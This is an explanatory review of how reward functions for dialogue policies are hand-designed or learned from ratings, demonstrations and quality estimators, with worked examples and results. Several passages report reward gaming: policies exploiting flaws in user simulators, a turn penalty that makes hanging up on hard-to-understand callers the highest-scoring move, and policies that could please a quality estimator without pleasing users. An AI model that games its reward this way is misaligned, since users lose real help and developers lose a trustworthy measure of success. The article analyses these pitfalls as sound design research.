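# Learned and Hand-Designed Reward Functions for Dialogue Policies

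## Dialogue policies and the reward they are trained on

A dialogue system is a program that holds a conversation with a person, in speech or in writing, to answer questions, complete a task such as booking a table, or simply chat. Its dialogue policy is the component that decides what the system does next, such as asking a question, checking something it may have misheard, giving an answer or saying goodbye. Traditionally, engineers wrote the policy by hand as a flow chart, with boxes for the situations a conversation could reach and arrows for the things a caller might say. In the late 1990s, Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini proposed treating the conversation as a series of decisions that a program could learn to make by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well things went. Young, Gašić and colleagues credit them with this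 idea in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2013), a review of the systems that grew out of it.

A policy trained this way tends towards whatever gets the most reward, so its behaviour depends heavily on the reward function, the rule that calculates the reward. A designer can write this rule by hand, choosing its terms and weights, or an algorithm can fit it to evidence about which conversations went well, which produces a learned reward.

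### A restaurant dialogue

*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) uses a telephone service for finding restaurants in Cambridge, England. Its database held about 150 venues. Callers could narrow the search by type of food, area and price range, then ask for a venue's phone number, address or postcode. In one example, a caller wants an expensive restaurant that serves English food. The system proposes Cote, and the caller asks for the phone number, hears it, says thanks and hangs up.

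A speech recogniser turns the caller's opening request into words. A language understanding component reduces the words to a dialogue act, a compact record of what the speaker is doing and with which details. Here, the caller is informing the system that food is English and price is expensive. A state tracker merges this with whatever came earlier in the call. The policy then picks a dialogue act for the system from a fixed list, which had 20 entries in the Cambridge service. In this call it offers a venue, though it could reasonably have asked which part of town the caller prefers or checked the word "expensive". A language generation component turns that choice into a sentence.

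The policy therefore receives the tracker's summary and returns an act, without handling any words. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) and *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) both describe this chain of understanding, tracking, policy and generation as the typical design for systems that carry out tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, most commercial systems still followed it in 2020 because developers found separate modules more stable and easier to interpret than one large network.

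### States, beliefs, actions and returns

The mathematics comes from the Markov decision process, a general model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. The state is everything about the conversation so far that matters for the next decision. Young and colleagues divide it into the user's goal, the user's latest utterance and the history of the dialogue. An action is the act the policy picks, and a turn is one exchange between user and system.

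The trouble is that the system cannot observe the user's goal. It has only the recogniser's output, and Young and colleagues put word error rates at 15 to 30 per cent in places such as cars and public spaces. Many systems therefore keep a belief state, a probability distribution over what the user might want, and the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (the "POMDP" of the review's title). After an action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

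b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum carries the old belief forward, allowing for the chance that the state has changed. The factor in front of it weights each possible state by how well it explains the recogniser's output. Suppose a caller is equally likely to want the north or the south of town, and does not change their mind. The recogniser outputs "south" with probability 0.7 when the caller wants the south and 0.2 when the caller wants the north. One "south" raises the belief in the south from 0.5 to about 0.78, and a second, independent one raises it to about 0.92. A system that keeps only its latest best guess cannot build up evidence from repeated requests in this way.

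The policy, written π, maps the belief state to an action. A confirming question may be worth the caller's time at a probability of 0.78 but not at 0.92. In one of the noisier calls that Su and colleagues print, the system offers a restaurant that matches on price, the caller asks for something else, and the system asks the caller to confirm that the area is the south before it tries again.

After each turn, or only at the end, the reward function issues a number r. The return is the sum of these numbers over the dialogue, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

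R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 20 in the third turn adds 16.2 to the return, and the same reward in the tenth turn adds about 7.7. With γ at 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. The value function V(b) is the expected return if the system starts from belief b and follows its policy to the end. Q(b, a) is the expected return if the system first takes action a from belief b and then follows the policy. A policy can learn to ask questions because training aims at the return and not at the next reward. A confirmation, for example, uses up a turn and earns nothing by itself, but it may prevent a wrong offer two turns later.

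The right reward depends on the system's purpose. Gao and colleagues list typical rewards for several kinds of dialogue system. In their list, the number of turns per conversation counts against a booking system but in favor of a social chatbot, which its makers want people to enjoy talking to.

### The training loop

In each training turn, the policy receives the current belief state and usually takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, because Q-value estimates for untried actions are unreliable. The user then replies, the tracker updates the belief state, and the reward function assigns a reward.

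Monte Carlo optimisation, the simplest algorithm that Young and colleagues describe, updates its estimates of Q only after a dialogue ends. It calculates the return from each turn onwards, then estimates Q for each combination of belief and action as the average of all the returns recorded for that combination. If callers hang up dissatisfied whenever the system offers a venue based on an uncertain belief, the average return for offering at that belief eventually falls below the average for confirming, and the policy starts confirming instead. Since beliefs vary continuously, the algorithm groups similar ones together. For a system with five summary features and ten actions, Young and colleagues report that 750 to 1,000 groups and around 100,000 practice dialogues were enough.

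Other algorithms update the estimate after every turn, or skip Q and adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the expected return. In all of them, the reward is the training loop's only information about whether the conversation was good.

### Language-model assistants

A chat assistant built on a large language model is also a dialogue policy. Its state is the conversation so far and its action is the whole reply. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) describes this as the common formulation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains assistants on people's judgements of their answers. One network now handles understanding, tracking, policy and generation, and it chooses among all possible strings of text instead of 20 acts. *ATPO* (2026), on medical dialogue, calls the full reply a "macro-action" and each token (a word or fragment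 of a word) within it a "micro-action".

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, also hid the user's goal from the assistants they trained, which saw only the transcript of a conversation of up to five exchanges. At the end, two other language models that had a description of the goal each gave a score from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. Older, task-based rewards are also still in use. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) considers outcomes such as a resolved complaint or a purchase, and in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) every conversation ends with the user accepting or rejecting.

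### Where the practice dialogues come from

Research groups cannot ask people to make 100,000 calls to a half-trained system. Developers train dialogue systems with simulated users, paid subjects, and members of the public who have needs of their own, the same three settings that Young and colleagues distinguish for testing.

A user simulator is a program that plays the user. The classic kind works on dialogue acts rather than words. It draws a plausible user act from a probability model, based on the system's last act and the dialogue so far, and a separate error model then garbles that act as a speech recogniser would. A simulator lets the policy practise with very little effort, but the policy also adapts to the simulator's faults. Young and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning is extremely good at exploiting inconsistent simulator behaviour, so a policy can score very well against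 the simulator it trained with and then do poorly with real users. One precaution is to test the policy on a different simulator.

Developers now commonly prompt a language model to play the user. These simulators write more fluently than earlier ones, but they still behave differently from people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an automated agent, and tested 31 language-model simulators with the same agent. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while a group of people tested in place of a simulator scored 92.7.

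Suh and colleagues measured how this affects training. They trained copies of one small assistant, each against a different simulator, and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained against a role-playing language model won 51 per cent of comparisons with the untrained original, which is no better than chance. The copy trained against a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58 per cent. This result favours simulators built from human data, but in the ranking by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM-8B, a simulator built in much the same way, scored only 62.0, well below the best general-purpose models. Open-ended chat and customer service are different settings, and resembling a user may not be the same as being useful for training. It is still unclear which simulator a developer should choose.

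Paid subjects get a written task, talk to the system and then rate the conversation. Crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk have made them much cheaper to recruit than laboratory volunteers, and algorithms that learn from fewer examples have made it practical to train policies with them. Su and colleagues trained each of their policies on 500 of these calls. But a person who isn't really looking for a restaurant has little reason to pay attention, and some of the subjects forgot parts of the task.

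Real users care about the outcome, but they are also the hardest to get, since a researcher needs either a commercial partner or a service that the public wants. Carnegie Mellon University solved this with a telephone line for bus times in Pittsburgh. An automated system answered the line outside office hours, and other groups could try out their own systems on it. In practice, developers combine sources. According to *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (2021), they usually train the policy on a simulator until it performs well, then try it with people. Gao and colleagues suggest an earlier stage in which the system imitates recorded human conversations.

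### Objective and subjective success

Most rewards for task-based systems depend on whether the dialogue succeeded. There are two ways to decide that, and they give different results for the Cote call. The caller was a subject whose written task was to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The caller never asked for the address, and the system never gave it.

Objective success compares the dialogue with the goal that the researchers wrote down in advance, and by that standard the call failed. Subjective success is the user's own answer to a question such as "Did you find all the information you were looking for?", and the caller reported success, having received everything they asked for. Under a common reward of 20 points for success minus one per turn, these three exchanges earn 17 points if success is subjective and −3 if it is objective. The choice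 of measure therefore determines whether training encourages or discourages the same words and actions.

The system is hard to fault here because it answered every request it got, yet the objective measure penalises it for the caller's forgetfulness. Users' own reports are unreliable too. Young and colleagues observe that many users will say yes out of politeness, or no because they expected far too much. A more basic limitation of the objective measure is that someone must know the user's goal beforehand. Researchers know it when they use simulators or paid subjects, because they set it themselves. Nobody knows the goals of members of the public in advance, so the measure can't be used once the system is in real use.

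The same split has appeared in tests of language-model agents. Zhou and colleagues used tasks from τ-bench, a set of airline and retail customer-service problems that counts a conversation as successful if the company's database ends up in the expected state. The result of this all-or-nothing check was largely unrelated to how good people thought the interaction was. The check also gives the same mark for completing a request as for correctly refusing one that the company's rules forbid, although participants could report these two outcomes separately. These findings call for some caution because later audits found faulty tasks and faulty checks in this version of τ-bench, and the participants were paid to play customers.

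### What it means to learn a reward

*Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management for the Age of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes imitation learning from reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, an algorithm uses conversations conducted by human experts to train the policy to do what the expert did in each state. This involves no reward, and the policy has no way to distinguish good departures from the expert's habits from bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is given, and the algorithm searches for actions that score well under it.

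Reward learning comes before policy training. The algorithm takes dialogues and some evidence of their quality and produces a scoring rule, which is then used to train a policy. Because the rule can score conversations that no expert ever held, the policy can do better than the people in the data. This matters in spoken dialogue, where Su and colleagues see no reason to assume that a human standing in for the system acts optimally, especially when the speech recogniser makes many mistakes. The risk is that training also optimises the policy for any errors in the learned rule.

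The evidence comes from three sources. Ratings are judgements of finished or partial dialogues, made by users or by annotators who read the transcripts, and a model that learns to predict them can score new dialogues without further human ratings. Demonstrations are recorded dialogues in which a human took the system's role, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from them under which the human's choices score well. Metrics are quantities that a program can compute, such as task completion, length or the number of confirmations, and some rule must combine them into a single number. The sources overlap in practice, because the weights used to combine metrics can come from a regression on users' ratings.

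## Hand-designed rewards and why they are hard to specify

Hand-designed rewards for task-based systems usually depend on two things, whether the dialogue succeeded and how many turns it took. The commonest version is the one that gave the Cote call its 17 points:

R = 20 · S − N

The reward is 20S − N, where S is 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed, and N is the number of turns. The policy loses one point every turn and receives the 20 points only at the end, if the dialogue succeeded. *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) uses these values as its baseline for consistency with earlier work.

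Another version also penalises failure, and scales the success reward and failure penalty to L, the maximum number of turns in a dialogue. The policy gets 2L for success, −L for failure and −1 for each turn. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019) used this reward for three of the systems it compared, with L set to 40. A ten-turn dialogue then earns 70 points if it succeeds and −50 if it fails.

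The two formulas differ less than they seem to. With L at 40, the second one comes to

R = 120 · S − 40 − N

The 40 points are subtracted from every dialogue's return, so without discounting they don't affect which policy has the highest return. Removing them leaves the first formula with 120 in place of 20. In both formulas, the designer chooses only how many turns a success is worth.

In the late 1990s, Levin and Pieraccini wrote the objective as a cost to be kept low. In this approach the designer lists whatever makes a dialogue expensive, gives each item a weight, and adds up the results:

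C = Σᵢ WᵢCᵢ

A lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dialogue Systems* gives this formula with four example costs: dialogue length, internal processing, database access and user satisfaction. A program can log the first three, but satisfaction has to come from the user. Suppose the designer keeps only length, at one point per turn, and adds a cost of 20 for failure. Then C = N + 20(1 − S), which is the standard reward with its sign reversed, plus a constant. The approach was becoming part of the state of the art when Pietquin and Renals (2002) pointed out that the quality of the learned strategy depends on how the designer defines the optimization criterion.

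### How one number settles the system's behaviour

Suppose the caller probably said "expensive". The restaurant system can offer a venue straight away, with a 0.80 probability that the call succeeds, or first ask the caller to confirm the price range, which takes one more turn and raises the probability to 0.84.

With a success reward of 20, the confirmation question gains 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 points and loses 1, so a well-trained policy skips it. With a success reward of 40, the question gains 1.6 points and still loses 1, so the policy asks it, even though the caller and the speech recogniser are the same. By picking 20 or 40, the designer has decided whether the system checks what it heard, quite possibly without having thought about confirmations.

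More generally, if success adds w points and each turn subtracts one, an extra turn increases the expected reward when it raises the probability of success by more than 1/w. The threshold is 5 percentage points when w is 20 and 2.5 when w is 40. Takanobu and colleagues' values are equivalent to a w of 120, which lowers the threshold to about 0.8 percentage points, so the policy should ask almost any question that makes success more likely.

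The discount factor can reverse the decision again. If the success reward is 40, γ is 0.95, and the call would otherwise end in its fifth turn, asking for confirmation lowers the expected return by about 0.8 points. The policy therefore goes back to skipping the question, because asking it adds a turn and also delays the success reward.

In the position paper *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Tim Paek of Microsoft (2006) calls the reward function "perhaps the most hand-crafted aspect" of the framework, even though reinforcement learning was supposed to free developers from writing dialogue rules by hand. He argues that a policy's behaviour is very sensitive to the reward, and that designers almost always set the reward by intuition rather than from data. To change it sensibly, a developer has to understand how the values for different states and actions affect one another.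 Paek suspects that many developers would do better to write rules they understand.

Paek offered these as opinions and ran no experiment. Ultes and colleagues later did, with simulated users in six domains that included restaurants, hotels and laptops. They kept the turn penalty at −1 and searched each domain for a better success reward than 20. They chose values from 14, for restaurants in Cambridge, to 47, for laptops and for restaurants in San Francisco. Raising the reward to 47 for laptops increased the success rate from 44.6 to 54.6 per cent and the average dialogue length from 7.5 to 8.7 turns. Lowering it to 14 for Cambridge restaurants reduced the success rate from 88.8 to 86.2 per cent, which shows that a person choosing from the curves produced by a systematic search can still pick the wrong value.

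Scored by the original formula, the laptop policy trained with a success reward of 20 averages about 1.4 points (20 × 0.446 − 7.5), and the one trained with 47 averages about 2.2. The second policy is therefore better even by the formula used to train the first. The lower reward led to worse learning rather than a sensible preference for brevity, at least within the 4,000 dialogues that each policy had for training. Perhaps the algorithm can more easily distinguish a larger success reward from noise. A designer who knows exactly how many turns a success is worth to users may still have to train with a different number.

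### What the formula needs and what it misses

To calculate S, a program needs the user's goal, which is rarely recorded outside experiments. Takanobu and colleagues get it from their simulated users. They count a dialogue as successful only if the system has supplied every piece of information on the user's list and every booking meets every constraint.

Even a recorded goal can go out of date. In an example dialogue from Takanobu and colleagues, a user asks for a cheap five-star hotel. There isn't one, so the system suggests three stars instead. The user would rather have four stars, even at a higher price, and now also wants parking. A program that scored the dialogue against the original goal would fail every continuation, including one that satisfied the user. MultiWOZ, the collection of human conversations that the paper uses, also records the changed goal. That works when researchers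 supervise the data collection, but a live system would have to infer the change from the conversation, which it may have misunderstood.

The right penalty for each turn may also depend on what the user wants. Paek imagines someone who calls an airline's booking system, apparently to buy a ticket, but turns out to be comparing prices for a holiday. The system should keep the call short for a buyer, but someone who is browsing may want a longer conversation, so the penalty should shrink or disappear. The designer could make the reward depend on the type of user, or train a separate policy for each type, but either way the system has to identify the user's type. Adding user types also enlarges the state space, which may make training impractical. Paek also doubts whether every dialogue has an objective that anyone could write down.

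The turn penalty is the same whatever the system does, so until the dialogue ends the policy gets no information about which of its actions were good. If a ten-turn call fails because of one bad offer in the sixth turn, the nine reasonable decisions are penalised too. Averaging over dialogues eventually separates the good actions from the bad, but it takes many dialogues. According to Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, the problem grows with the task, because a user who needs a hotel, a restaurant and a taxi has a longer conversation and the system has more actions to choose from. An untrained policy may hardly ever succeed at such a task, which slows learning. The all-or-nothing check makes this worse, because a dialogue that arranges everything correctly but leaves out one requested postcode counts as a failure,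 just like a dialogue that arranges nothing.

A turn penalty can also make giving up the higher-scoring choice. Suppose the line is bad, the system needs eight more turns to finish, and its chance of success is only 30 per cent. Under the standard reward, carrying on is worth 20 × 0.3 − 8 = −2 points, while saying goodbye at once is worth about 0. The best policy is therefore to hang up on the callers the system has most trouble understanding, which no designer intends.

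With a success worth 120 points, continuing earns 28 points more than stopping, so the system no longer has an incentive to hang up in this case. The larger reward may not be enough in practice, since GP-MBCM, a baseline that Takanobu and colleagues trained with it, still held very short dialogues that tended to fail. A system can also end a dialogue early without hanging up. In the hotel example, it could have booked the three-star hotel without asking, which would have shortened the dialogue but annoyed the guest.

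If the designer raises the success reward to prevent all this, the way the policy reaches success has little effect on its total reward. Ultes and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps asking the user to repeat things. When a success is worth 120 points, ten extra requests increase the expected reward if they raise the chance of success by nine percentage points, even though most people would lose patience long before the tenth. When the success reward is too small, Ultes and colleagues expect the system to irritate users with unsuitable offers before it has found out what they need. A designer who adjusts the reward in response to complaints about one of these faults will eventually cause the other.

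A turn count is a crude measure of user annoyance. The system loses one point for asking for the price range, whether it is asking for the first time or the fourth. Paek mentions that some errors bother people more than others. Acting on something the user never said, for instance, can be worse than failing to accept something they did say. A designer can add penalties for repetition and misunderstandings, but each needs a weight, and each new weight changes the effect of the existing ones. Takanobu and colleagues expect balancing these weights to become a serious problem as systems take on tasks that span several domains.

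According to Takanobu and colleagues, designers often end up adjusting the reward until the policy behaves as they want. This is slow, because every change means training the policy again. Ultes and colleagues needed 9,000 simulated dialogues per domain to try nine settings of a single weight this way, so they developed a more efficient search method. Adjusting the reward like this also makes the designer's own impression of the dialogues the real standard. The final formula is simply one that produced dialogues the designer liked, and it may not work as well with a different speech recogniser or a different group of users.

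Adjusting the reward is especially awkward when only one behaviour needs fixing. Paek describes a customer who complains about a puzzling action several exchanges into a call. In a system with hand-written rules, the developer finds the relevant condition in the code and changes it. With a trained policy, the developer may have to adjust the reward, the state space, the model of how states change, or the discount factor, and any of these adjustments can alter the system's behaviour elsewhere.

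### The case for writing the reward by hand

Despite these faults, a hand-designed reward has the considerable advantage that people can read it. Before training anything, a designer could work out the confirmation example and when hanging up is the best policy, with one line of calculation each. With a neural network fitted to thousands of ratings, the only practical way to learn how much reward a confirmation gets is to try the network on examples. Paek warns that developers with little experience of optimisation may accept the default values and later wonder why the system behaves as it does, but someone who knows how to analyse the reward can find the explanation.

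The formula also makes the designer's goals explicit, so colleagues can dispute them. If a company values a successful booking at 50 turns of a customer's time, for example, someone can object that no customer would agree. Paek says this explicitness also helps with experiments, because a developer can remove a feature from the system and see whether the average reward falls. He cautions that using the reward to compare a trained policy with hand-written rules can be unfair, because the policy has been trained to maximise it over thousands of dialogues and the rules usually haven't been tuned for it. A fair test would first tune the rules to the same reward.

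Ultes and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, without asking anyone to rate a dialogue. Developers of tool-using assistants can also avoid collecting ratings when a program can check the outcome of a task. But on a public telephone line, the designer has to get S from the callers or from a model that predicts what they would say.

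## Fitting a reward to satisfaction ratings

A designer who doesn't know how many turns a success is worth can ask the users. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997), developed at AT&T Labs, gives a way to do this. It starts from a comparison of two Italian train timetable systems. One asked callers to confirm each detail before moving on, and the other repeated what it had heard in its next question. The first completed more enquiries, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and nobody could tell whether the extra success was worth the extra time.

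In PARADISE, people carry out set tasks with a system and then fill in a satisfaction questionnaire. The researchers measure how well each task went and record costs such as the number of utterances, or the number spent on repairing misunderstandings. They measure success with the kappa coefficient, which compares the details that user and system exchanged with the correct ones, and allows for matches that would happen by chance:

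κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the observed rate of agreement and P(E) is the rate expected by chance. If 79.5 per cent of the details are right and chance would give 7.9 per cent, κ is 0.78.

The measures come in different units, so each one is converted to a z-score, N(x), the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below its average. Multiple linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the users' satisfaction:

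Performance = α·N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

This is close to Levin and Pieraccini's weighted sum of costs, except that the weights come from users.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for 16 users. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The number of utterances drops out because it rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs. Two of the users get the right train, one after 10 repair utterances and the other after 0.5 (an utterance can count partly as a repair). The average is 18.5 repair utterances. Success adds 0.29 to both users' scores. Having fewer repairs than average adds 0.54 to the first score and 1.14 to the second, for totals of 0.83 and 1.43.

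With the same weights, the quicker system in the original comparison averages 0.44 and the system that confirms everything averages −0.44, even though the latter succeeds more often. The data are invented, and with so few users the difference isn't statistically significant.

Once the weights are known, the formula can score new dialogues without anyone rating them, as a reward function must. Walker and colleagues warned researchers to be cautious about applying a formula fitted to one system to another.

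### Two policies trained on a fitted formula

Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used PARADISE to train ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. In 219 calls from 73 people, ELVIS chose at random between several ways of behaving. It could lead callers through one question at a time or let them take the initiative, for example, and it had three ways of summarising a folder. After each call, the caller answered nine questions about it, which gave a satisfaction score of up to 40. The regression produced this formula:

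Performance = 0.27·Comp + 0.54·MRS − 0.09·BargeIn% + 0.15·Rejection%

Comp is whether callers said they had completed the task. Walker preferred this to κ because earlier results suggested it predicted satisfaction better. MRS is a recognition score based on how much of the callers' meaning the system understood. The last two terms are the rates at which callers interrupted the system and at which the system said it hadn't understood. The formula accounted for 39 per cent of the variance in satisfaction, and for about the same share in calls held out of the regression. People had to check the recordings by hand to calculate the recognition score and find the interruptions.

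The positive weight on rejections is odd because it means that, other things being equal, a call scored higher the more often the system said "I didn't understand you". Perhaps callers preferred this to the system acting on a mistake, or perhaps the regression couldn't separate rejections from recognition quality, since the recognition score already took rejections into account. Either way, a policy that could decide when to reject an utterance might have learned to do so needlessly. ELVIS couldn't learn this because its designers had fixed when it rejected utterances.

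The only reward was the formula's score, given at the end of each call. The trained policy guided callers with one question at a time and, when several messages matched a request, started reading the first one. Six new users then made 18 calls to it. Average satisfaction was 31.7, up from 27.5 in the training calls, and reported completion rose from 85 to 94 per cent.

The calls also got longer, from 20.0 to 25.8 user turns. Under the standard hand-designed reward, the average would have fallen from −3.0 to −7.0, putting the new policy below random behaviour even though callers liked it better. But there were only six users, and Walker didn't train a second policy on the hand-designed reward for comparison. Walker also points out that rewarding completion alone would have taught the system nothing, since callers could complete the tasks whichever strategies it used.

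Rieser and Lemon (2008), in *Learning Effective Multimodal Dialogue Strategies from Wizard-of-Oz data*, fitted a reward before they had a working system. They wanted a music player for cars that could answer aloud or show a list on a screen. They ran a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which six hidden operators played the part of the system for 21 subjects in a driving simulator. The operators did not always respond well. One answered a driver's request for Madonna by displaying 1,711 items.

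Rieser and Lemon used regression to predict how easy the users found the task:

TaskEase = −20.2·length + 11.8·completion + 8.7·multimodal score

The multimodal score came from four questions about the mix of speech and screen. Length affects this score, whereas the ELVIS formula has no term for it. The same method can therefore give quite different rewards for different systems and users.

A simulated user can't fill in a questionnaire, so Rieser and Lemon also fitted curves that predict the multimodal score from the number of items presented. The curve for the screen peaks at about 15 items and crosses the line for speech at three. The reward therefore favours reading out very short lists, showing longer ones on the screen, and narrowing the search before the list gets too long.

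They trained a policy on about 20,000 simulated dialogues and compared it with one that imitated the human operators. In simulation, the trained policy needed 5.9 system turns per dialogue, compared with 8.4 for the imitation. The trained policy collected about 50 times as much reward in simulation and almost 18 times as much with real users. These ratios mean little, because adding a constant to every dialogue's reward would change them without changing either policy, and only one of the policies had been trained to maximise that reward. Users' ratings are better evidence, and they were 10 per cent higher on average for the trained policy. The human operators had set a fairly low standard, though. Rieser and Lemon (2011) later reported, in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, that the operators' average ratings for using speech and screen together ranged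 from 1.67 to 3.5 out of 5. They also checked the fitted reward against real users' preferences and found it stable and accurate.

### Objections to a linear formula

In 2003, Larsen objected that neither theory nor experiment supported modelling performance as a linear function of task completion and costs. Walker and colleagues had already noted that they were assuming the effects could be added up, and that later data might show otherwise. A linear formula subtracts the same amount for every repair, whether it is the first or the fifth and whether the call succeeds or fails. Rieser and Lemon's curve for the screen clearly doesn't fit this form, because users liked longer lists up to a point and then liked them less, which a single weight on the number of items can't express.

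A fitted formula carries over to some systems better than others. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests in which researchers fitted PARADISE to one telephone system and used it to predict ratings of another. The predictions were much better for a train timetable system than for a voice dialling system. The survey adds that PARADISE can predict ratings but can't distinguish between groups of users. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers now use PARADISE mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

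The biggest problem in using this reward for policy training is getting the information it needs. Fitting the weights requires questionnaires, which members of the public seldom have the patience to fill out. The formula also usually includes task completion, so, like the hand-designed reward, it requires knowing the caller's goal.

### Estimating interaction quality

In *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (2017), Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues trained a classifier to predict satisfaction without ratings from users or any information about the task. Trained annotators supplied the ratings instead, to reduce the wide variation that users' ratings of their own dialogues tend to show. The rating, called interaction quality (IQ), runs from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied).

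The training data came from calls to the Pittsburgh bus line by people who wanted to catch a bus. Three annotators rated 200 calls (4,885 turns), judging after each turn the quality of the call up to that point. Each turn's label was the median of the three ratings.

Sixteen features describe the call at each turn. Some concern the latest exchange, such as whether the recogniser produced a result, how confident it was, whether the system was asking for confirmation, and whether it had just repeated its previous question. The rest are counts, averages and rates over the last three exchanges or the whole call. None of the features is specific to buses, so they can also describe a call about restaurants. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, learned to predict the IQ label from these features.

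The predicted rating for the last turn then replaces success in the reward:

R = −T + 5(iq − 1)

T is the number of turns. A rating of 5 is worth 20 points, the same as success under the standard reward, and each step down the scale reduces this by 5 points.

Ultes and colleagues illustrate the difference with two successful calls about restaurants. In the first, the caller asks for expensive European food and the system repeats its welcome message. It then asks for the price range three times in a row before suggesting a café. The call takes seven turns, and the estimator gives it a 1. In the second, the system asks some unnecessary questions but finds a restaurant in six turns, and the estimator gives it a 4. The success reward hardly distinguishes the two calls, giving them 13 and 14 points, while the IQ reward gives them −7 and 9.

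The second call also shows a limit of the repetition feature, which only compares a question with the one immediately before it. The system asks the caller to confirm "international" twice, with a question about price in between, so the feature doesn't count the repetition, though the caller may well find it annoying.

### How accurate the estimator is

Ultes and colleagues measured accuracy as unweighted average recall, which is the share of turns with each rating that the classifier gets right, averaged over the five ratings. The classifier scored 0.55, compared with 0.20 for guessing and 0.69 for human annotators. If a prediction one step away from the label also counts as correct, the classifier's accuracy is 0.89.

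An error of one step changes the reward by 5 points, as much as five turns. The authors argue that this effect is small, but their argument holds only if the errors average out over many dialogues. If the estimator consistently underrates calls with a certain kind of confirmation, for example, the policy will learn to avoid that confirmation.

*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) later found that the score of 0.55 was also too high. Each example in the data is a call up to a certain turn, so the example for turn 30 is almost the same as the one for turn 31. The usual test had split examples from the same call between the training and test sets, which rewards memorising. Under that test, a neural network scored 0.78, well above the human annotators. When Ultes put each call entirely in one set, the support vector machine scored 0.44, or 0.86 with neighbouring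 ratings counted as correct.

### Policies trained on estimated quality

Ultes and colleagues trained policies with simulated users in six other domains to test whether the estimator worked as a reward outside the bus service. They set the simulator to garble the user's meaning 0, 15 or 30 per cent of the time. They trained each policy on 1,000 dialogues, tested it on 100, and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the results for three of the domains.

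| Domain | Error rate | Success with success reward | Success with IQ reward | Estimated IQ with success reward | Estimated IQ with IQ reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 0% | 98% | 98% | 3.88 | 3.96 |
| | 15% | 86% | 85% | 3.51 | 3.76 |
| | 30% | 84% | 76% | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| Cambridge hotels | 0% | 97% | 96% | 3.02 | 3.32 |
| | 15% | 79% | 66% | 2.69 | 3.21 |
| | 30% | 62% | 55% | 2.13 | 2.72 |
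| Laptops | 0% | 85% | 89% | 2.68 | 3.11 |
| | 15% | 59% | 63% | 2.12 | 2.97 |
| | 30% | 45% | 41% | 2.10 | 2.52 |

Estimated IQ was higher with the IQ reward in all 18 combinations of domain and error rate. Success was usually about the same, which is impressive for a reward that contains no information about the user's goal. But success fell significantly in four combinations, including Cambridge restaurants at 30 per cent errors and Cambridge hotels at 15 per cent, and didn't rise significantly in any.

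Ultes and colleagues suggest that noise makes successful and failed calls harder to tell apart, because both are full of misunderstandings. Suppose the estimator gives a noisy call a 3 if it succeeds and a 2 if it fails. Success is then worth 5 points instead of 20, so an extra turn is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points rather than 5. The policy is therefore likely to stop asking useful questions. The hotel results at 15 per cent errors fit this explanation, since the average dialogue shortened from 7.3 turns to 6.5 as success fell. Ultes and colleagues propose a reward that combines success and satisfaction as a possible remedy.

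The rise in estimated IQ is weaker evidence of user satisfaction than it appears, because the estimator that measured it also supplied the reward. Successful training would raise the estimates even if the policies had learned to score well on the estimator without satisfying users any better.

### The trial with paid callers

Ultes and colleagues also trained policies on calls from people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, this time only for Cambridge restaurants. They compared three rewards, training two policies with each. The first used callers' reports of success, and counted only calls where the report agreed with the recorded goal. The second used estimated IQ. The third used the same formula as the second, but replaced estimated IQ with the callers' own satisfaction ratings on a six-point scale.

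All three rewards led to similar success rates. Callers were slightly more satisfied with the IQ policies than with the success policies, and slightly more satisfied again with the policies trained on their own ratings. The simulations couldn't provide this result, because it required callers to judge the policies in addition to the estimator. The evidence is not strong, since the paper presents curves without exact figures or significance tests, and two policies per reward is a small sample.

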